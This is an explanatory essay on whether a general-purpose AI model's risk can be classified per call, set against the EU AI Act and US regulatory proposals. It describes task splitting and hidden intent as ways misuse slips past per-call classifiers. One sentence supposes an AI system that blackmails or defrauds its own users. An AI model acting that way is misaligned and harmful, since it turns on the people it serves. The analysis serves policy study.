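# Can the risk of a general-purpose AI model be classified one call at a time?

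## Calls, uses and why the two may not match

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and wasn't built for one application. Examples include Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. People use the same model to write computer code, shorten reports and explain tax forms. Most older systems were narrower. *Effective AI Regulation Requires Understanding General-Purpose AI*, a commentary that Brookings published in January 2024, compares general-purpose models with a model that helps a bank decide on loans. The loan model takes a fixed set of inputs and predicts one thing, such as whether an applicant will repay, so anyone who knows which model it is knows roughly what it is for.

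That inference fails for a general-purpose model, even within a single field. The Brookings researchers use hiring as an example. An employer can have the model score applications, as older hiring software did, or summarise interviewers' notes. The candidate can use the same model to write a cover letter, and a former boss can use it to write a reference. A lawmaker worried about discrimination would probably care much more about the scoring than about the cover letter.

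Lawmakers can choose where to attach legal duties. Use-based regulation ties duties to what people use an AI system for, such as deciding who gets a loan. Model-based regulation ties them to properties of the model, such as its capabilities or the computing power used to train it. Entity-based regulation ties them to the company that develops the models, for instance once its yearly research spending passes a set figure. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss all three and argue for regulating the company. The EU AI Act started from uses. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a catalogue of AI definitions, describes the 2021 proposal as organised around a system's intended purpose.

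A regulator can look up a company's research budget, or estimate the computing power behind a model, without reading anyone's conversations. How people use the model is harder to find out. Since these models answer requests one at a time, the obvious place to start is the individual request.

### Calls, sessions and accounts

A call is one request to a model and the model's answer. A session is a series of calls that share one conversation history. An account is the registered identity a customer uses to open sessions, and it lets the provider link those sessions.

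Someone chatting with Claude or ChatGPT sees a continuous conversation, but each new message triggers a separate call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the service as stateless by default, which means that the customer's software must send the full conversation with every request. The model reads it and writes the next reply. Customers can also write the model's earlier "replies" themselves, so the history sent with a call need not be a record of a real conversation. OpenAI's guide for programmers likewise treats each text request as independent, though customers can link a call to the previous response or to a stored conversation that they can reopen later on another device.

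A provider may keep records of calls even when the model is "stateless", meaning that it reads only what each call contains. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but customers can turn this off. Anthropic offers zero data retention for ordinary calls, which means it does not keep a customer's calls after answering them, though it excludes some models. A provider that keeps nothing can still judge each call as it arrives, but can compare it only with earlier calls that the customer chooses to include.

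The account holds much more than text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, transaction history, IP address, device and general location. It also covers prompts, uploaded files and anything provided to prove identity or age. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a passport or similar document in a few situations, sometimes with a live selfie. An organisation has to supply its legal name, address and registration number. All this can establish who a customer is, but proof of identity does not show what the customer will do with an answer.

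Some judgements require information from across an account, even when nobody suspects misuse. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is a teenager from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the account is used and how long it has existed. One question about algebra at four in the afternoon could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher, but a few months of questions narrow down who is asking.

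That picture fits a person with a personal subscription, but many calls reach the provider through another company, such as a travel agency with a chat assistant on its website. The provider's customer is then the agency rather than the people typing. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not cover the content of such business traffic, because separate contracts govern it. The provider depends on the agency to tell the agency's users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a scrambled identifier to each request, so that calls from one person carry the same label without revealing a name. Sometimes the traffic also passes through a relay service run by a third company. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how software firms that use Vercel's relay can pass such labels on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If no one sends a label,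 the provider may be unable to distinguish a thousand users from a single busy account.

### Sorting by content and sorting by use

Whether a program can sort a call by topic or content is a different question from whether it can sort the call by the risk of the use that the call serves, though the two are easily confused.

There is decent evidence that a message can be classified by topic. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations from five chatbot platforms, used a fairly small language model to assign each user message to one of 24 topics. To check the results, two of the researchers labelled 100 English messages by hand and settled their disagreements, and the model matched the settled labels 82% of the time. The sample was small, but the two researchers had not agreed on every label either, and they could resolve their disagreements by rereading the message because the topic was in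 the text.

Purpose is harder to judge, even where nothing is at stake. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a message is likely to be part of someone's work. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. Both labels are sensible, but either could be wrong, since a beautician might ask about the ice and someone might be helping a friend with the complaint. Such errors hardly matter in a survey as long as they don't all lean one way, but they could matter a lot in a decision about one person. The survey's classifier also receives the earlier messages in the conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, similarly supplies the previous five turns when it labels a message's intent. "Intent" there means whether the user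 is asking for information, wants a task done or is just expressing something, not what the user will do afterwards.

A rule about content can be strict and still easy to apply. UC San Diego's *Safety and security*, a guide for people who build software on the university's AI service, includes a sample policy that a request violates if it asks for credentials or secret keys. A reader can tell from the request alone whether it violates the policy. An administrator locked out of her own server would violate it by asking for credentials, just as a thief would, because the policy applies whatever the reason for the request.

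Sorting by use is a different task because the use mostly happens after the model has answered, where the provider doesn't see it. Sometimes the text makes the use clear, as when a user announces a plan to hurt someone or asks for something with almost no innocent application. Otherwise the provider has to infer the use from the wording, earlier calls or what it knows about the customer.

A provider may classify risk one request at a time but act against a user or a whole organisation. OpenAI says in *Safety checks* that it sorts individual requests to GPT-5 and later models by level of risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue, usually past seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user after a violation it is highly confident about.

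### Dual use, task splitting and hidden intent

Suppose someone asks a model to write a warm review of a small Italian restaurant and to mention the friendly service. A diner who enjoyed her evening might post it under her own name, or the owner might post the same text while posing as a diner. This is an example of dual use, where the same knowledge, tools or work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Even if the diner gave her name, the date and what she ate, the review would be just as useful to a dishonest owner. Reading the review more closely would not show which use was intended, because the text can be identical in both cases.

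Task splitting means dividing a project into requests, none of which shows the whole project. For example, a woman planning her father's seventieth birthday party might ask for a cake recipe that feeds thirty, a list of songs from his youth, and a polite note to the neighbours about noise, each on a different day and in a new session. Even if she openly writes "for my father's seventieth" at the top of every request, no single call shows how big the party is, what it will cost or whether anything is still missing. None of these requests is dual-use. Most large jobs reach a model this way simply because people work on them a part at a time.

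A user can also hide his intent in a single call, without splitting the task across several. Suppose a man asks a model how to find out a woman's ring size without asking her, and says he is buying a present for his sister, when he actually plans to propose to his girlfriend. Both purposes are harmless, but as in worse cases, the provider knows his purpose only from what he says. He could also have hidden it without lying, by not saying why he wanted to know.

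The same request can involve several of these difficulties, and discussions of misuse often raise them together. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over several sessions, describes harmful goals that users pursue through subtasks that look benign individually. This is task splitting, usually combined with hidden intent. Distinguishing the difficulties is still useful because different information is relevant to each. Joining the woman's sessions would reveal the party, but joining the diner's might reveal nothing if she only wanted the review. The man with the ring might give himself away in his other conversations, or he might repeat the story about his sister.

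### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it to a category, such as allowed or blocked. The invented counts below illustrate a few terms for describing how good a classifier is. They cover 1,000 calls, of which the classifier flagged 100.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
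| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are harmful, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of harmful calls that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are harmful, here 40 of 100, or 40%. A false positive is a harmless call that the classifier flags or blocks, and there are 60 of them. So this classifier catches most of the harmful calls, but most of the calls it flags are harmless. Precision falls as the base rate falls.

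The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a classifier. The one in the table classifies 930 of 1,000 calls correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 950 right.

Counting harmful sessions or accounts instead of harmful calls may give very different figures. An account used for a harmful project might send hundreds of calls, most of them about ordinary things. Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces also makes counting harder, because it is unclear whether each piece should count as harmful.

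The table also depends on someone knowing which calls were harmful. A careful human reader can identify a call's topic, but may be guessing about its use as much as the program is, because both have the same text.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

European and American laws and bills show what lawmakers want to attach duties to and what someone would have to know about a call to apply those duties, but they don't show that anyone can get that information. Rules for chatbot answers in China, for DNA orders and for cash payments can show what authorities do when they have to judge items one at a time, although an order or a payment differs from a conversation in ways that limit the comparison.

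Safeguards on products in use are more relevant to the question. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review by the research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring of traffic and access control as separate practices. Access control is based on who the customer is. It includes verified access, which gives sensitive capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Much of what outsiders know about either practice comes from companies reporting on themselves.

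Published cases of misuse can prove that something happened and show which clues revealed it. But they include only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so they reveal little about how many went unnoticed. In experiments, researchers plant the harmful projects themselves, so they can count how many a classifier misses. However, the mix of harmful and harmless projects is artificial. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but common in test sets that researchers build to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed limit on false positives instead of the F1 score, a popular measure that combines precision and recall and shifts with the base rate.

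## How the EU AI Act judges risk by intended purpose

Under the EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, companies that sell AI systems in the European Union have to work out how risky a product is before customers use it. The classification depends mainly on what the company says the product is for. Regulators can therefore categorise a product without seeing anyone's conversations, but the category cannot be used to distinguish between two people who type the same words.

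The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, may go on sale if they meet requirements such as documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mostly carry transparency duties. The remaining systems, a large group, pose little or no risk. These levels apply to AI systems, meaning products such as a chat assistant. The general-purpose model inside the assistant falls under separate rules.

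A company that develops a system and markets it under its own name is the provider. A person or organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, is a deployer, unless the use is for a personal, non-professional activity.

### From purpose to risk category

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. An inspector establishes this purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. The definition does not cover what customers actually do with the system.

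Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a company sells a homework helper and landlords start using it to compare tenants, that may be misuse in this sense even if the landlords mean no harm. Under the Act's wording, foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk, but if a system is already high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use.

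Article 6 contains two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows this route. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A provider on this route therefore has to consider the effects of a failure as well as the system's intended purpose.

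The other route, Annex III, matters more for chat assistants. It is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and the courts. The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how providers should apply the list. Providers classify their own systems before putting them on the market. If a system's intended purpose includes a listed use, having a person check every result does not by itself remove the system from the high-risk category.

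Article 6(3) lets a provider out again if the system does only minor work within a listed use. Four kinds of work qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- preparing for an assessment

The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. According to the European Commission, software that sorts school applications by the grade each child wants to enter can qualify for the exception, because it does not evaluate the children. Software that scored or ranked the children probably would not qualify.

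In another pair of examples, a program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen would fall outside the high-risk category, while one that works out the necessary qualifications itself would fall within it. The difference is who decided what the job requires, which nobody could tell from the text because both programs could produce the same description word for word.

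A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can review the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The draft also deals with task splitting, but only within products. If a company divides its hiring software into modules that look harmless on their own, the Commission would treat them as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same would apply to AI agents that work through linked actions. This should stop providers from using product design to avoid the category. It does not help with a user who spreads a project over several sessions, because doing so does not change the product's design.

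### When an assistant is for everything

All this is fairly easy to apply to a product with one purpose, but harder to apply to a chat assistant, which its provider may advertise as useful for almost anything. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, an authority would read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents together. If they present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the authority would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. This would apply in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

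A sentence in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring decisions would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) commented in June, during the consultation on the draft, that this "may set a high bar". Many providers advertise general-purpose AI for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III. These providers could easily add an exclusion to their terms, but they would also have to change how they sell the product.

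A more basic objection to the wording is that paragraph 12 treats the foreseeability of a use as evidence that the provider intended it, although foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. A provider that has never mentioned hiring could therefore be treated as having intended its system for hiring. The European Commission also describes the Annex III list as targeted, so that most systems in the eight areas avoid unnecessary burdens. That description is hard to reconcile with a rule that could make some of the most widely used assistants high-risk as a whole. In a footnote about software for comparing business tenders, the Commission accepts that a system is not high-risk merely because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed person's offer. This is consistent with paragraph 12 only because the tender software, unlike the assistants, has a definite purpose.

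Still, there is a decent case for paragraph 12. The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) includes advertising, so a company whose advertising shows recruiters how to shortlist candidates has little ground to object if an authority relies on it. Without a rule like this, a provider could choose its own risk category by editing one sentence of its terms. These arguments are much stronger against a provider that advertises to recruiters than against one that does not mention them.

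The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from an association of privacy professionals, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The report also mentions that more than 110 EU businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcement, though they objected to the timing rather than to paragraph 12. The Commission later extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Secure Privacy expects authorities to start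 from the Commission's reading.

### Five CVs and two senders

Suppose two people give a chat assistant the same five CVs and the same request to rank them for a junior accounting job. One is a human resources student practising at home with CVs from her tutor, and the other is an employer with five real applicants. The assistant might well return the same ranking to both. The table shows who would have which duties under the high-risk rules once they apply, if authorities follow the draft guidelines.

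| | Provider presents the assistant as useful for anything | Provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Category of the assistant | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Provider's duties | All the high-risk requirements, such as risk management, documentation and logging | None of these |
| Student's duties | None | None |
| Employer's duties | Those of a deployer | Unclear: either none, or all those of a provider |

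The student has no duties in either column, because practising at home is a personal, non-professional activity. In the first column, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the applicants that it is using the system. It would have these duties even if it also read all five CVs itself. The provider could not rely on Article 6(3) either. The European Commission lists a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" ranking as an example of a high-risk system.

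In the first column, the assistant is high-risk both when the student practises with it and when someone else asks it for a cake recipe. In the second, the assistant as the provider sold it stays outside the high-risk category even when an employer uses it to rank real applicants. The category applies to the product, so nobody has to assign a risk level to each call, and each party's duties depend on its role. The provider would struggle to classify calls, since it could not tell from five CVs whether there was a job. An authority investigating the employer would have better evidence, such as the job advertisement, the emails to applicants and the name of the person who got the post.

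The uncertain entry in the table comes from Article 25(1). Someone takes on a provider's duties by putting their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A software company that turns a general assistant into a recruitment product has clearly changed its purpose, but it is much less clear that an employer does so by typing a request. If typing a request is enough, a small firm that uses the assistant on five CVs becomes its legal provider and owes documentation it cannot produce. If it is not, nobody has high-risk duties for a kind of use that Annex III lists, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

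The original provider must normally give a new provider documentation and technical access, but Article 25(2) releases it from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether a single request can change a system's purpose.

The provider and the employer would also answer to different authorities. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission's AI Office supervises most assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can order such a provider to keep data the office needs to check compliance. National authorities continue to supervise the employer.

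### The separate track for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

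Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models regardless of which products use the models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

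Articles 51 and 52 classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. A provider whose model meets the condition has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of business users.

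Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider might well use a classifier on incoming requests to help reduce risk, but Article 55 doesn't list requests that providers must block.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further and covers how the company manages risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which a provider must define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles entity-based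 regulation, although a property of the model still triggers the requirements.

The two tracks can give different results for the same product. A CV-ranking program is high-risk even if the small model inside it is far below the compute threshold. An assistant built on a very capable model may avoid the high-risk category if its provider has carefully excluded every use in Annex III.

### The prohibitions added in 2026

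Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned certain AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Lawmakers were thinking especially of "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Although the bans concern particular content, for the most part they do not depend on the individual output. The European Parliament and Council set different tests for providers and deployers.

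A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. It can also break the ban with a system meant for something else, such as a general image generator, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes. A provider could therefore be in breach even if it forbids such images in every document it has published. Foreseeable misuse can help bring a system under this ban, but under the wording of Article 6 it cannot make a system high-risk.

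The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, mention possible safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering content, restricting use and detecting abuse. These should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, which is a standard for how the system behaves over many requests. A single image that slips through would not prove a breach by the provider, because the result must be reproducible and the safeguards inadequate. But the safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or someone reports, so one image can require the provider to act.

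A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, which includes bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to do so. Accidental generation does not break the ban, nor does lawful work with a system whose safeguards are poor. Of the Act's provisions discussed here, this one comes closest to judging a single request, because one deliberate use might be enough to break it. An authority would still have to establish the deployer's purpose. How far the ban applies to private individuals is less clear, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use, though criminal law may well cover what they do.

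Even the output may not show whether the material is unlawful. A picture of an adult does not show whether that person consented, so a provider that intends its system for such pictures needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Consent makes no difference for child sexual abuse material, but the ban makes an exception where national law recognises a right to handle it. The exception can cover police investigating a crime and testers checking that a system complies.

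### Which dates apply

Official pages disagree about when lawmakers adopted the 2026 amendments. The European Parliament research note gives 29 May. According to the text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed on 8 July, which is the date in the regulation's title and the one to cite. The European Parliament and Council regulation appeared in the Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. With its changes, the main dates are these:

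| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibitions on intimate material without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
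| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament note.

High-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer who uses a chat assistant to rank five applicants in December 2026 therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act yet, no matter how the provider describes the assistant.

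## American proposals to regulate uses, models or developers

Under the EU AI Act, a chat assistant's legal category depends mostly on how its provider describes its purpose. Congress has passed no comparable law, and American writers on AI policy still disagree about whether the law should regulate uses, models or the companies that develop them. They argue mostly about innovation and cost, but their proposals also differ on whether anyone has to work out what a single call is for, and on who that would be.

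### The case for regulating use

The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Harm happens when someone uses a model.
- The same model serves good and bad uses.
- The user, or the deployer who offers a product built on the model, knows the purpose.
- So legal duties and penalties belong with the user or deployer.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers. Similarly, Congress never regulated the technical protocols behind websites and email, but people who break the law online are still liable. Perault adds that fraud and civil rights laws have no exception for AI, and that start-ups can't afford the lawyers that rules on model development would require. He wrote the essay for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm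 that invests in technology start-ups and so has a financial interest in lighter rules for them. According to the firm's notice below the essay, some of its information comes from companies in its funds.

AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), makes a similar comparison with web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose developers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them either. He would regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

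The hammer comparison fits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, better than it fits ChatGPT or Claude. A manufacturer has no further contact with a hammer after selling it, and a developer who releases an open-weight model is in roughly the same position. But OpenAI and Anthropic receive the requests that people type into ChatGPT and Claude, and could refuse one if they knew what it was for.

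The deployer may not know the purpose of a call, so it is also a little too simple to say that "the user or deployer" knows it. A travel agency knows why it put a chat assistant on its website, but not why a particular visitor asks which hotels accept cash. Perault and others who would regulate use can reply that the visitor knows, and that the law can hold the visitor responsible. Under that argument, nobody has to classify the call when it arrives, because a court can establish later what the visitor did.

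### A fake review and the law that punishes it

In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng doubts that anyone could train a model to refuse to write fake product reviews, because he doesn't see how it could distinguish a spammer from a real customer who wants help with an honest review.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has banned fake reviews and related practices such as buying positive reviews. Ng notes that the ban isn't aimed at the companies that make the models. The FTC also doesn't need to see the request that led a model to write a review. Once the review is online, an investigator can ask whether the reviewer bought the product, who paid for the review and how many others came from the same source, and little of this information would have been in the call to the model.

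The ban still leaves websites and regulators to find the fake reviews. They have better evidence than the model had, but they may have millions of reviews to check. Ng points out that similar wording used to reveal fakes, and that AI can now word each one differently.

The threat of a penalty may deter some spammers, but the penalty itself comes after the fake review has gone online. This delay is tolerable when the harm is that some people buy a poor blender, because the website can delete the review and a fine can cost the seller more than the review earned.

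Ng's other example is the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that had passed the Senate but not the House when he wrote. It would impose civil penalties for creating and distributing pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent, whether the maker used an AI model or Microsoft Paint. This example supports his argument less well, because a court could award the victim money but couldn't recall every copy of the image.

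Punishment comes too late for the largest harms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One of its examples is expert-level help with a biological weapon. No court can compensate the dead, hardly any attacker could pay for a billion dollars of damage, and an attacker prepared to die is unlikely to worry about prison. Laws against attempts and conspiracy let police intervene earlier, but only if somebody notices the preparations, some of which may be visible only in the attacker's calls to the model.

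None of this is a reason not to ban fake reviews, but it means the argument for regulating use is strongest where society can tolerate the harm happening before it punishes those responsible.

### Tiers of use and the covert misuser

John deVadoss also argues for regulating use, in a February 2026 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He divides uses into tiers of risk, with open-ended chat in the lowest. Like the EU's risk categories, tiers work best when a deployer has already chosen a use. A bank that installs a model to assess loan applications can look up the tier and prepare before the first customer applies, so it classifies its product once instead of classifying each call.

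A user who hides his misuse is harder to assign to a tier. Suppose a man asks a chat assistant for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then sends it to hundreds of people who owe him nothing. If the tier depends on his actual use, he belongs well above the lowest one, but only he knows that, and he won't report himself. If it depends on the product, he is in the lowest tier along with everyone else who is chatting. Either way, nobody applies stricter rules to him when he makes the request.

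The provider could move a fraudster who asks for letters demanding payment to a higher tier only by inferring his purpose. The call alone would reveal little about that purpose, since many honest people need to write to customers who haven't paid. Once he has sent the letters, fraud law applies to him whatever his tier.

Classifying open-ended chat by the worst things people might do with it would put every capable assistant in a higher tier. The tiers would then no longer help separate risky uses from harmless ones.

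### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general version of Ng's point in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudster emails people to get them to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious content is in the attachment or on the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

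Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model. An email service can examine a message's sender and links as well as its wording, so it is better placed to classify the message than the model was to classify the call that produced it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree. They think safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. An article in Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about testing before release. No test can cover every tool and setting a system will encounter, because some of the tools don't exist yet. The article therefore recommends continuous evaluation in real use.

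Still, some dangers don't depend on what a user intends. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own users. Such a tendency would probably develop in training, and most users would be unable to detect it. A witness made a similar argument in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca. The witness said that nobody can list everything people will do with a system like ChatGPT, and that some of the more extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model.

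The phishing example also involves an easy task. Most people can write an email about a deadline without help, but few could give expert help with a biological weapon. Context still determines whether such help leads to harm, but the ability to give it is a property of the model, and testers can learn a good deal about that ability without knowing who will ask.

Those testers don't need to classify any customer's call. But if they find that the model can give dangerous help, its developer must either withhold the capability from everyone, including customers who want the knowledge for legitimate research, or find some way to tell customers apart.

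### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that frontier AI rules triggered mainly by use would require lawmakers to foresee the uses of a technology that may create entirely new ones. Such rules could also be more burdensome than they sound, a point Ball had already raised in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

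Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to jobs or services. Because the bill also counted small choices along the way as decisions, they think it could have covered an employer who posted a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it, and perhaps even one who had a model draft the job description. The employer in their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted as a user, but a larger company would still have had the problem.

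An employer under such a law would have to classify some of its own calls to the model. Drafting a job description might count, while correcting its spelling presumably wouldn't. The employer would at least know the purpose of each request, so the difficulty would be the legal definition and the paperwork.

Model-based rules can be applied without examining individual calls. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. An amendment limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or over $500 million in damage.

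Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, at about the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that was better at coding than many leading models but was almost certainly below the compute threshold. Compute is also hard to count. It isn't obvious whether to include work repeated when a failed training run restarts from a saved copy, or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

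Lawmakers could refer to dangerous capabilities directly, but a developer might then avoid the law by not looking for them. Some risks don't come from a single powerful model. Many small models could work together, or a company could guard its research so badly that a foreign government steals it.

They would therefore apply the law to companies that spend, or plan to spend, more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The duties could range from publishing information about safety tests to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer or use independent auditors for risky decisions. It could report new capabilities at regular intervals, which would avoid the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

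American regulators already oversee many banks and insurers at the level of the firm. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug doesn't usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

A developer might try to split its spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. This resembles task splitting but should be much easier to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers, and admit that they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other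 countries' cooperation, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

A spending threshold doesn't require anyone to classify a call. But a company that has to manage the risk of misuse may well decide to screen requests, as some already do with classifiers. It would then still have to judge calls, with no better information about their purpose than it had before the law.

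### What California and New York enacted

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was close to the use-based argument. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill imposed strict rules on models because of their size and paid too little attention to whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its duties also apply whether or not a model is deployed in a high-risk environment, but they are lighter. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

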